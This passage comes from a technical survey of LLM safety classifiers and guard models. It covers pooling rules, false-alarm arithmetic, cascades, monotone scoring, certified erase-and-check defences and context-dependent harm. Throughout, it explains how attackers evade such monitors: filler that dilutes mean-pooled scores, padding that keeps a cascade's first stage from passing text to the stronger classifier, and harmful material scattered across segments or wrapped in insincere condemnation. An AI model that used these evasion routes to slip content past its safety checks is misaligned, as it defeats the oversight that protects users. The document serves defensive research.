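A window that suppresses stray tokens can also suppress a harmful answer of a few words. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out that rules requiring long runs of high scores do well on benchmarks whose harmful responses are long. Such rules cannot catch an answer of one to three tokens, but those answers are rare in most test sets, so missing them hardly affects the average results.

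HaloGuard 2.0, a small streaming guard model from Astroware, stops a response after one very high score or two moderately high scores in a row. The two-score rule comes from Qwen3Guard-Stream, which requires two tokens for every flag. *SentGuard* (2026) instead checks each complete sentence before releasing it, on the grounds that verdicts on single tokens are unstable and cause frequent false alarms.

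No pooling rule can help if the token scores reflect the wrong thing. In HaloGuard's first training set, only 2.2% of the unsafe responses began with safe text. The resulting model based its classifications largely on the prompt rather than the response. Lenin and colleagues tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. They then trained a new model with 106,043 additional responses designed around the first model's errors. About half of the unsafe ones began harmlessly, and the training labels marked where each became harmful. Averaging the old and new models' weights raised the mean F1 score on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false positives by 38%.

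Other streaming models may have learned the same shortcut. *NExT-Guard* compared where streaming classifiers intervened in 300 responses with where annotators marked the first harmful token. Qwen3Guard-Stream and another model trained on token labels tended to stop the response before the harm began. The paper attributes this to keywords, but a model that had already judged the prompt would also stop too early. On a benchmark of harmful responses, an early stop counts as a success, so recall alone cannot show whether the classifier recognised the harmful span.

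## False alarms and cost when many segments are scored

A system that flags a text whenever any segment scores above the threshold risks a false alarm with every segment it scores, whether the segments are chunks, windows or single tokens. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a harmless segment with probability p, and its errors in different segments are independent. It passes one harmless segment with probability 1 − p and all N segments of a harmless text with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The false positive rate for the whole text is therefore

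1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose a text is flagged whenever any of its segments is flagged, and false alarms are independent across segments. With a false-alarm rate of p = 0.1% per segment, 9.5% of harmless texts with 100 segments are flagged, and 63% of those with 1,000. To hold the rate for texts of N segments at a target a, the operator needs p = 1 − (1 − a)^(1/N), which is very close to a/N when a is small.

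| Segments | False positive rate for the text, at 0.1% per segment | Rate per segment that keeps the text at 1% | Threshold this requires | Recall on one harmful segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 2.33 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 3.09 | 82% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% | 3.72 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.001% | 4.26 | 40% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0001% | 4.75 | 23% |

In the last two columns, the scores of harmless segments are assumed to follow a normal distribution. The threshold is given in standard deviations above their average. The harmful segment's score averages 4 on the same scale, with the same random variation.

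The table shows that filler can help an attacker even though it cannot lower the maximum segment score. If the operator raises the threshold to keep false alarms constant as segments are added, recall on the same harmful segment falls from 95% to 23%. The decline is slow because going from 100 segments to 10,000 raises the threshold by only about one standard deviation. Under mean pooling, the same padding would shrink the harmful segment's contribution to a hundredth of what it was.

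When a classifier scores each segment of a text separately, even a modest false positive rate for whole texts can require a very low rate per segment. *SentGuard*, which checks responses sentence by sentence, wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe responses on average. If each response had 20 sentences and errors were independent, that would correspond to wrongly flagging fewer than 0.4% of sentences.

### Overlap and correlation

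False alarms on segments of the same text are not independent. Suppose a probe averages its scores over every window of 16 tokens in a 10,000-token text, and each window has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm. There are 9,985 windows, and if they were independent, the text would have a false positive rate of 63%. But neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so they tend to raise false alarms together. Scoring only the 625 windows that don't overlap would produce a rate of 6%. The true rate lies somewhere between 6% and 63%, and the operator has to measure it.

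Segments of the same text also tend to share a topic, so their false alarms are correlated. Suppose 1% of harmless texts are about chemistry, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of their segments but only 0.001% of the segments in other texts. The average is still about 0.1% per segment. With 100 segments per text, the classifier flags nearly every chemistry text and 0.1% of the others. In total, it flags 1.1% of harmless texts, compared with 9.5% if the errors were independent, but about 90% of those false alarms fall on people writing about chemistry.

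*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of length in an experiment comparing probes that warn when a language model is about to get stuck repeating itself with flags placed on tokens at random. To raise an alarm on no more than 5% of normal responses, the random flags had to fall on only about 1 token in 10,000, and for 1%, on about 1 in 50,000. At the 5% setting, they still "detected" about a third of the repetitive responses from one model, because those responses all ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens. Random scoring had an AUROC of 0.89 on that model. A benchmark in which harmful texts are longer than harmless ones will therefore overstate the accuracy of any classifier that takes the maximum score across a text.

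### Thresholds that depend on length

The simplest way to account for both the number of tokens and the correlation between them is to calibrate the threshold on whole texts, which requires no formula. De Negri and colleagues ran each probe on normal responses and chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the responses raised any alarm.

Calibrating the threshold works only if the calibration texts resemble the traffic. One probe had a false alarm rate of 5.6% on new responses to the same kinds of prompt used for calibration. On programming and medical questions from other sources, the rate was 0.3%, so the threshold was far higher than it needed to be for those questions.

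Longer responses can also produce more false alarms. *Temporal Risk Assessment and Concept Editing for Safer Language Generation* (2026) set thresholds for two streaming detectors at a 5% false positive rate. On one of two datasets, most of the false positives for both detectors came from the longest fifth of the safe responses. An operator who saw only the overall rate would not know that most false alarms affected users with long responses.

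An operator can avoid this by sorting harmless texts into length bands and setting a threshold for each band. The best evidence for the method comes from detectors of AI-written text. Many of these average their evidence over the text, so they tend to raise more false alarms on short texts, where averages vary more. A threshold that suits long texts can therefore be too low for short ones. If words were independent, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate at 400 words would have a rate of about 12% at 100 words.

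*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested length-matched thresholds on Kazakh text. A threshold calibrated on full passages wrongly flagged 5.6% of 50-word human texts. Thresholds fitted to human texts trimmed to the input's length reduced this to 1.5% and caught 79.4% of 50-word machine texts. Also retraining the detector on shorter texts lowered false positives only slightly further, to 1.3%, and reduced recall to 67.3%. The paper recommends reporting the error rate for the input's length along with each score.

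It isn't always predictable whether shorter texts will raise or lower the false alarm rate. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) derives a rise in false alarms on short texts, but notes that the average score of human text may also change with length. For the score it examined, a threshold set on long texts was too strict for short ones, which led to missed machine text instead of false alarms.

Calibrating for very long texts requires many very long harmless texts, which are scarce. In the Gemini probe study, Kramár and colleagues had 812 of them for testing. Even a probe that flags none of 812 prompts could have an actual false positive rate of nearly 0.4%, which is high for a service with millions of users.

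### Requiring several high scores in a row

A system can also ignore isolated high scores and flag a text only when two segments in a row score high. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 0.1% of segments, this rule would falsely flag about 0.1% of 1,000-segment texts, compared with 63% if one high score were enough. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calls its version of the rule "debouncing", after the technique that keeps a switch from registering one press as several.

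Correlation between false alarms takes away much of the benefit of requiring two alarms in a row. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the same 0.1% of segments produces at least one alarm in 39% of the texts and two in a row in 22%, so the rule removes less than half of the false positives. The rule also works better for tokens and overlapping windows than for separate chunks, because a short harmful span often fits inside one chunk and produces only one high score.

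Another approach controls false alarms over a text of any length. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a test for spotting language model runs that are going wrong. Applied to harmful text, it would track the ratio

probability of the scores so far if the text is harmful / probability of the same scores if it is harmless

and raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α. For α = 1%, that is 100. On harmless text the expected value of the ratio stays at 1 however long the text gets, and a theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 100 to 1%. In practice the developer has to estimate the two probabilities from examples, which weakens the guarantee.

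This test is a poor defence against padding because it brings back dilution. When segments are independent, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per segment, and harmless segments mostly contribute negative terms. A long harmless opening can push the ratio so close to zero that a short harmful span cannot raise it to 100. Restarting the ratio whenever it falls below 1 would fix that, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

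### How weak a signal anyone can find

Statisticians have worked out how much of this difficulty is unavoidable. A scan statistic tests for a raised stretch in a noisy sequence. It slides a window along the sequence, divides the sum of the scores inside by the square root of the window's width, and keeps the highest result. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (Walther, 2021) reviews the simplest case, in which n independent scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0, except in one stretch of w scores, where they average μ.

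If there is no raised stretch, the best window of width w still reaches about √(2 log(n/w)) by chance. A raised stretch scores about μ√w. It stands out if

μ > √(2 log(n/w) / w)

When the stretch is a small part of a long sequence, no test can reliably detect it just below this limit, even if its length is known in advance.

The table applies this to a harmful span of 50 tokens. It shows roughly how far each harmful token's score must exceed the harmless average, in standard deviations, for each of three pooling rules to detect the span. The column for the mean assumes a 1% false positive rate, and the others use approximations for long sequences.

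| Length of text | Mean of all tokens | Highest single token | Best 50-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 tokens | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 47 | 2.5 | 0.63 |

Making the text a thousand times longer multiplies the amount by which harmful tokens' scores must exceed the average by about 32 for the mean, but less than doubles it for the window. In a million-token text, neither these three rules nor any other can detect harmful tokens whose scores exceed the average by less than about 0.6.

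The mean score detects weak evidence spread through the whole text better than the highest score does. Suppose all 10,000 tokens tend to score 0.05 above the harmless average. Together, these excesses add up to 500, five times the sum's random variation of 100. No single token stands out, because 0.05 is tiny compared with the chance variation in the highest score.

Higher criticism covers the cases in between, where the raised scores are few but scattered. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. By chance alone, one would expect 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned Tukey's idea into a general method. For a significance level α, they compute

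√n × (fraction significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

and take the highest value over a range of levels. For example, 1,000 harmless segments should include about 10 that score in the top 1% for harmless text. If a text has 25, the formula gives 4.8, which is strong evidence that something is wrong even if no single segment would justify a flag.

Donoho and Jin worked out when each method succeeds. They write the number of raised scores as n^(1−β) and the amount by which each is raised as √(2r log n). As n grows, the best possible test succeeds if

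- r > β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- r > (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Higher criticism works in all of these cases, even when r and β are unknown. For every β, the maximum works only under the second condition, which is stricter when β is below 3/4. With 10,000 scores, the maximum is therefore as good as any method when up to about 10 are raised, higher criticism is better between about 10 and 100, and an ordinary sum starts to work beyond 100. If 50 scattered scores are raised, each must be about 1.2 above average for higher criticism to work and about 1.5 for the maximum. If the 50 are next to each other, 0.46 is enough for a scan, so a scan makes more sense for a single harmful passage.

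An operator rarely knows how long the harmful span will be, but Walther reports that scanning with many widths at once loses little statistical power if each width has its own threshold. With a single threshold, the narrowest windows cause most of the false alarms and raise the threshold needed for the wider ones.

These results rely on assumptions that classifier scores often violate. *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* (2025) shows that noise with only slightly more extreme values than the normal distribution can invalidate the standard thresholds for a scan over many widths. A probe that occasionally gives a technical term a very high score may produce such noise. Walther describes an alternative that groups windows of similar width and sets each group's threshold by simulation, so it doesn't depend on the normal distribution. For a classifier, an operator could set these thresholds using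 a large collection of harmless texts instead of a simulation.

Higher criticism also treats the scores as independent, but a harmless chemistry textbook may have hundreds of slightly suspicious segments for the same innocent reason. Padding can also make the test less sensitive. If padding expanded the text with 25 suspicious segments from 1,000 segments to 100,000, about 1,000 suspicious segments would be expected by chance, with a typical variation of about 31, which would hide the surplus of 15.

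### A second check

Instead of acting on a flag at once, a system can send the text to a slower and more accurate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues gave the cost of such a cascade in their 2025 study of cheap classifiers:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

f is the share of harmless texts that the first stage passes on. Harmful texts hardly affect the cost because they are rare. With a cheap first stage, the cascade cost less than a tenth as much as running the best classifier on everything, with little loss of performance. Some cascades slightly outperformed the best classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first removes many texts that the second would have wrongly flagged.

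A two-stage system can save much less computation on long texts. If the first stage wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments, and one flagged segment is enough to send the whole text to the second classifier, 63% of harmless 1,000-segment texts will be sent on. Sending only the flagged segments, on average one per text, avoids most of that extra computation. It also keeps filler out of the second classifier's input, which matters if that classifier is a guard model prone to dilution, but it loses whatever context the rest of the text provided.

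In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, Gemini 2.5 Flash checks only the prompts the probe is uncertain about. The weighted average error rate across all their tests was 2.04% for Flash alone and 2.64% for the probe alone, and the best cascade's was lower than either.

They give two figures for how often the cascade defers to Flash in the same setting, 8% of prompts in the main chart and about 3% in an appendix. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If the deferred prompts are of average length, that cost would mean deferring about 2% of prompts, so it may refer to another setting. All three figures imply a large saving over running Flash on every prompt.

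The evidence that the cascade is more accurate is weaker. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most settings, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into the ranking. The intervals also measure different things, since the probe's show how much the result might change if the researchers trained another 100 copies and picked the best, while Flash's reflect only the limited number of test prompts. The researchers compared thresholds on the test data, which may make the best setting look slightly better than it is. The error is also averaged over all the tests, so it does not show how the cascade handles long prompts.

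Anthropic has published figures from real traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues), which describes two cascades. In the earlier one, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it sent about 10% of traffic on to the second stage. The formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the published share. The system used 5.4 times less compute than Anthropic's previous single classifier, but a factor of three came from a more efficient second-stage model.

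A probe replaced the first stage, which had accounted for most of the cost. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the final score was a weighted average of the two scores. This system cost about a fortieth as much as the single classifier. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. The earlier cascade had refused 0.036%, so the cheaper system did not improve on this measure, although the two figures come from different periods and models.

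Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2025 that if an attacker can get the weak first classifier in a cascade to classify a prompt as harmless, the strong second classifier never runs on it. If the first classifier is a mean-pooled probe, padding could achieve this, however well the second handles long texts.

### How many flags are wrong

In Anthropic's trial, fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges the probe passed on were eventually flagged. Such a low share is normal when harmful texts are rare.

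Suppose a service receives a million texts a day, each with 100 segments, and 100 of the texts are harmful. A classifier that flagged nothing would be right 99.99% of the time, so accuracy is almost useless for judging a classifier here. If a classifier catches 90 of the harmful texts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, it also flags about 95,000 harmless texts, so 99.9% of the texts it flags are harmless.

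Reducing the false-positive rate per segment to 0.01% cuts the false flags to about 10,000. Even if the classifier still catches 90 of the 100 harmful texts, more than 99% of its flags are wrong, which is far too many for automatic blocking. If a second classifier clears 99% of the false flags and confirms 90% of the correct ones, about 100 false flags and 81 correct ones remain, which a small team could review in a day. But 19 harmful texts now get through, up from 10 with the first classifier alone.

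## Scores that added text cannot lower, and harm that depends on context

A classifier is monotone if adding text to a document can raise its score but never lower it. Max pooling over fixed token scores has this property, as does a spam filter in which no word can lower a message's score. Padding cannot hide a harmful span from such a classifier, but context that might show a suspicious text to be harmless cannot lower the score either.

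### Non-negative word weights

Suppose a filter adds up word weights and none of them is negative:

score(T) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0

Here xᵢ is the number of times word i occurs in the text T, and b is a constant. If someone adds words to T to make a longer text T′, each count stays the same or rises, so

score(T′) − score(T) = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ′ − xᵢ) ≥ 0

If added text cannot lower a classifier's score, a text that scores above the threshold will still do so after an attacker pads it. This guarantee holds for any amount of filler, even if the attacker knows every weight. The attacker would have to remove malicious features instead, as Microsoft points out about monotone malware detectors.

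In the earlier naive Bayes example, two words with weights of −1.4 each cancelled one with a weight of +2.8. Under the constraint, the two words would each have a weight of 0. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) explains that such words still help set b during training, and therefore how much evidence of spam the filter requires. After training, they have no effect.

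The proof also assumes a fixed threshold. Harmless words in a long text can add up to a high score, so an operator might raise the threshold for longer texts. If so, an attacker can again hide a harmful span by adding filler.

### The price in accuracy

In 2008, Jorgensen and colleagues used a control experiment to measure how much accuracy a filter loses when it is trained only on terms that indicate spam. Added words had no effect on their logistic regression filter, but its recall never exceeded 0.723 and its precision never exceeded 0.931. A logistic regression filter trained on all terms had a recall of 0.986 on unpadded mail at a precision of 0.9.

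They also removed the neutral and legitimate groups of words from their term-splitting filter, which became immune too, with a maximum recall of 0.757. Some of the loss may come from how few words remained, since the spam-indicating group held only 10% to 30% of the original 500 terms.

Fleshman and colleagues started with the 10,000 most common words, and training determined which weights became zero. They also constrained two malware detectors: MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and a simpler model based on short byte sequences. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) trained decision trees on over a million Windows programs.

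| Task | Measure | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, 2006 collection (Fleshman and colleagues) | accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam, 2007 collection | accuracy | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Malware, MalConv | accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Malware, byte sequences | accuracy | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Malware, decision trees (Incer and colleagues) | recall at about 1% false positives | 74.6% | 61.9% |

Fleshman and colleagues consider the constraint acceptable for malware detection because it mostly lowered recall, and antivirus companies would rather miss a malicious file than block a good one. The monotone spam filters, however, seem to have flagged more legitimate mail than most users would tolerate. If the test mail had the same proportion of spam as the full collections, the reported precision and recall imply that the filters wrongly flagged about 15% of legitimate messages in the 2006 collection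 and 7% in the 2007 one.

Incer and colleagues found a drop of 13 points but did not separate its two causes. They imposed the constraint and also removed about half of the features, because an attacker could easily change those in either direction. The drop varied from 8 to 20 points across their five test dates.

They did keep one kind of evidence that suggests a program is safe, a digital signature from a trusted company. A malware author can remove a signature but can't easily forge one. They therefore counted the absence of a trusted signature as evidence of malware. An email filter could treat a verified sender the same way, but not friendly words in the message, because anyone can add those.

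A compromise is to flag a file if either a monotone or an ordinary classifier flags it. One such pair caught 73% of malware, almost as much as the ordinary classifier alone, at a false positive rate of 1.1%. The monotone classifier caught 56% by itself, and an attacker could not hide those files by adding features, but could still hide the other 17%, which only the ordinary classifier caught.

### Features that fall when text is added

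Non-negative weights don't stop padding from lowering a score if padding can lower the features themselves. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of a histogram of each character's share of a file's text. An attacker who can't delete a character can still reduce its share by adding others. On a standard feature set that includes such histograms, monotone decision trees withstood every automated attack on 73.5% of malware samples, compared with 75.0% for ordinary trees.

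The researchers chose 40 features because attackers can hardly reduce them. Monotone trees using these features withstood every attack, but their AUROC was only 0.76, compared with 0.92 for ordinary trees using the same features. The ordinary trees withstood the attacks on 99% of samples, so most of the practical protection came from the choice of features, although only the monotone trees had a guarantee.

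Adding text can lower a mean-pooled score even if every token score is positive. Text added before or after a message cannot lower the score of a filter that counts phrases, but a word inserted in the middle of a phrase can, because the filter may no longer match that phrase.

MalConv filled short files up to a fixed length with a special end-of-file symbol, and training had made that symbol raise the maliciousness score slightly. Content added to a file replaced some of the symbols and removed their contribution to the score. As a result, 0.6% of malicious files still evaded the non-negative version, while 95.4% evaded the ordinary one. Fleshman and colleagues suggest giving the symbol a value of zero. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that later studies found the non-negative network vulnerable to appended content.

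The protection also depends on which layers of a network are constrained. Fleshman and colleagues write that a network is safe if the final layer has non-negative weights and receives non-negative inputs, although in practice they constrained every layer. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, constrained only the output layer of an Android malware detector. An attacker with full knowledge of the model still evaded it every time, because added features could lower the values that reached that layer. Constraining every layer stopped the attacks but reduced the detector's F1 score from 37.5 to 13.1 out of 100.

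### Constraining only the last step

Herzog and colleagues avoided much of this loss with a detector called MalSets. It separately converts each of an app's text strings, such as the permissions the app requests, into 200 numbers. It then takes the highest value of each number across all the strings and adds up these maxima with non-negative weights. Because the strings do not affect each other, an added string cannot lower any maximum, and because the weights are non-negative, it cannot lower the score either. The part that converts each string into numbers needs no constraint.

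None of the five attacks tested evaded MalSets. When the last step of the same design allowed negative weights, the strongest attack evaded it 96.5% of the time. That version counted some of the 200 maxima as evidence of harmlessness, and the added strings raised those maxima. Kurita and colleagues' toxicity model had the same potential weakness.

The constraint lowered F1 on unaltered apps from 48.1 to 38.4. Herzog and colleagues then had an attacker modify every malicious app, and let the detectors learn from some of the results each month. The unconstrained design's score fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep the apps from being chosen for human labelling. MalSets, the monotone detector, stayed at 38.4, so in this test it scored lower than the unconstrained design only when there was no attack.

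Words in a sentence change each other's meaning much more than permissions in an app do, so filler can change a guard model's features for the harmful span before any pooling. To guarantee that added text cannot lower a text classifier's score, a developer would have to process each sentence or segment separately.

### Erasing text and checking again

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, found a way to protect any classifier, including a guard model, by running it many times. In its simplest form, their erase-and-check procedure works like this:

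1. Classify the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and classify what remains, then delete the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Flag the prompt if the classifier flags any version.

If an attacker has appended at most d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt, so recall on padded prompts cannot be lower than recall on the originals. Kumar and colleagues call this lower bound certified accuracy. It was 92% with Llama 2, a language model they prompted to act as the classifier, and 100% on 120 test prompts with DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned encoder.

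These percentages are the same for any d, but a larger d requires more computation and creates more chances for a false alarm. With d = 20, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version passed 98%. The computation depends heavily on where the attacker may have put the added tokens. The last column below is for a 100-token prompt, with up to 20 of those tokens added.

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check, for n tokens | Example |
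|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | about nd | about 2,000 |
| In two blocks anywhere | about (nd)² | about 4 million |
| Scattered one by one | grows as nᵈ | over 10²⁰ |

With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, checking a safe prompt for a single block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds. Checking for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

Kumar and colleagues designed the procedure to counter short strings that an attacker optimises by computer, rather than pages of filler. Suppose a 45-token harmful span comes first in a text of 3,000 tokens. To guarantee detection, the procedure must erase up to 2,955 tokens, and so process about 1,500 times as much text as a single reading would. If filler may appear on both sides of the span, the classifier has to check every continuous passage in the text, about 4.5 million of them. Chunked scoring checks only a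 few dozen passages, but none is guaranteed to match the harmful span exactly, so the classifier must still detect the span with a little filler around it.

The certificate also holds only if removing the added text leaves a plainly harmful prompt. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that check prompts, found that the guarantee fails when an attack has no added part that can be separated from the rest.

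Randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and averages the results, provides another family of certificates. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certified a safety detector based on GPT-4o against changes to 2.02 tokens on average, and a Llama-3-8B detector against changes to 6.41 tokens when the changes were confined to a region reserved for added text. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes words at a rate that depends on the length of the text, which increased the number of edits it could certify by more than 50% on average. These certificates still cover far fewer changes than the thousands of words in a heavily padded text.

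*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) instead applies formal verification to classifiers' internal representations. Every classifier in the paper, including ones built on BERT and Llama-3.1-8B, had regions in its representation space where harmful content could pass. These regions may not correspond to any text a person could write, so the result is stronger evidence that the classifiers lack a guarantee than that they can be attacked in practice.

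### When context excuses a passage

Chen, Wei and colleagues note that a certificate should not cover every possible addition, because enough added words can change what a request means. For example, a demand for dangerous instructions may become a request to explain why something is dangerous.

Someone posts a racist slogan as a comment. A newspaper quotes the slogan in an article condemning it, and a history lesson reprints it and asks pupils how such propaganda worked. Most moderation policies would forbid the comment and allow the other two. But the article and the lesson both contain the whole comment, and added text cannot lower a monotone classifier's score, so they score at least as high as the comment does. Any threshold that flags the comment therefore flags them too, and raising the threshold enough to allow the article also allows the comment.

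A better architecture can't let a detector excuse a slogan because of the text around it and still resist added text. Gimenez and colleagues proved that any detector an attacker cannot defeat with a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone one, after suitable feature processing. If the detector allows a slogan when a genuine condemnation accompanies it, an attacker can add a condemnation to get the same slogan through.

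Malware detectors face a similar conflict when a harmless app has all the features of a malicious one plus others. Herzog and colleagues found that monotone detectors using a fixed vocabulary of 10,000 features could not rank 32% of the malware above such an app. The figure was 3% when the detectors could use every string in an app. More detailed features can therefore remove many of these conflicts, but they can't separate a slogan from an exact quotation of it.

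How much this matters depends on what the classifier is for. Working instructions for a weapon are just as useful to a reader if the author condemns them, so a monotone rule suits that category well. An insult, a threat or praise for a massacre is harmful largely because of the attitude it expresses, which the surrounding text can reverse. In a related case, McKenzie and colleagues' probes did better on high-stakes conversations when they could use the whole context.

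Monotone scoring also lets other people get a harmless text blocked. Many prompts include web pages or messages that someone else wrote, and if one of those contains a harmful sentence, the legitimate text around it cannot lower the score. Kumar and colleagues see little risk of this because users have no reason to make their own safe prompts look harmful, but that reasoning does not cover text written by others.

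### Harm that no single part contains

The sentence "Poison is the only thing that will get rid of them" is ordinary household advice in a letter about rats, but a threat in a letter about the family next door. If the second letter names the family in its opening paragraph and uses only "them" after that, neither that paragraph nor the sentence about poison looks harmful by itself.

A system that scores segments separately and keeps the highest score cannot detect a threat that depends on reading the segments together. It has to give the sentence about poison a low score to avoid flagging letters about rats, and the paragraph about the family a low score to avoid flagging friendly letters about neighbours. The threatening letter's highest score is therefore also low. Jorgensen and colleagues' formula for combining parts does little better. If each of the two parts has a 5% probability of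 being harmful, the formula gives the letter a probability of 9.75%.

A monotone classifier that reads the whole text can detect harm that depends on context. For example, with a threshold of 1 and weights of 0.6 for mentioning poison and 0.6 for mentioning neighbours, it would flag a text only if both topics appeared. But it would also flag a long newsletter with one article about rat poison and another about a street party for neighbours, so a real classifier would have to recognise how the parts are connected.

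No monotone classifier can account for context that excuses a passage, but one that judges the parts of a text together can detect harm spread across them. Attackers can evade classifiers that judge each part separately by scattering material so that no segment looks harmful.

### Combining several readings

The table compares five designs, assuming that each classifier works well on the text it receives.

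| Design | Can filler hide a harmful passage? | Can context clear a quotation? | Can it catch harm spread over distant parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, whole text | yes | yes | yes, unless filler dilutes it |
| Separate segments, any flag counts | not if a segment isolates the passage | only within a segment | no |
| Monotone classifier, whole text | no | no | yes |
| Segments and whole text, any flag counts | not if a segment isolates the passage | only within a segment | yes, unless filler dilutes it |
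| Segments, then a whole-text reading that can clear flags | yes | yes | no |

Overlapping windows keep together a passage that a boundary would otherwise split, but they can't connect parts that are further apart than the width of a window. Suppose two 20-word sentences are harmful together and have 300 words between them. A window that holds both must have at least 340 words, so the two sentences make up at most 12% of it. The mean-scoring classifier in the earlier examples needed more than 20%, so it would miss them at any window width. Checking every pair of segments avoids the filler in between, but a 3,000-word text cut into 20 segments has 190 pairs. If the harm needs three segments, there are 1,140 combinations, and each one checked could cause a false alarm.

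A second reading of the whole text may catch harm that the segments miss or clear a passage that its context excuses, depending on whether the system lets it add or remove flags. Adding flags from this reading hardly helped in the LongGuard tests, but most of those texts had one complete harmful sample surrounded by filler, and such texts cannot show the value of connecting distant parts. The tests also count a harmful sample as harmful whatever surrounds it, so a system's score never drops for ignoring context that would excuse the sample.

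If the second reading can also clear flags, it can remove the mistaken flag from the newspaper article. But padding may then work again, because a guard model that drifts towards "safe" on long texts will clear passages that were correctly flagged in the segments. An operator can limit the damage by showing the second classifier only the flagged passage and a few hundred words on either side. An attacker can still put an insincere condemnation next to the passage, which the second classifier has to recognise as insincere. The operator could also let context clear quotations of hate speech but never instructions for weapons, because context does little to change the harm they can do.

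Judging input and output together handles one common case in which harm depends on two pieces of text. The response "Yes, that would work" is harmless if the user described a surprise party and harmful if the user described a way to hurt someone. Response moderation works this way, as in She and colleagues' tests. The input and output are already paired, so the software does not have to search for the pieces that belong together.

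Classifying the query and response together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, exposes the classifier to any filler in the query. Splitting the response and attaching the query to each chunk removes only the filler in the response. If the query and response are each 20 segments long, checking every query segment against every response segment means classifying 400 pairs. Checking the response alone takes much less compute and is unaffected by filler in the query, but it would always pass "Yes, that would work", even when the query makes that answer harmful.
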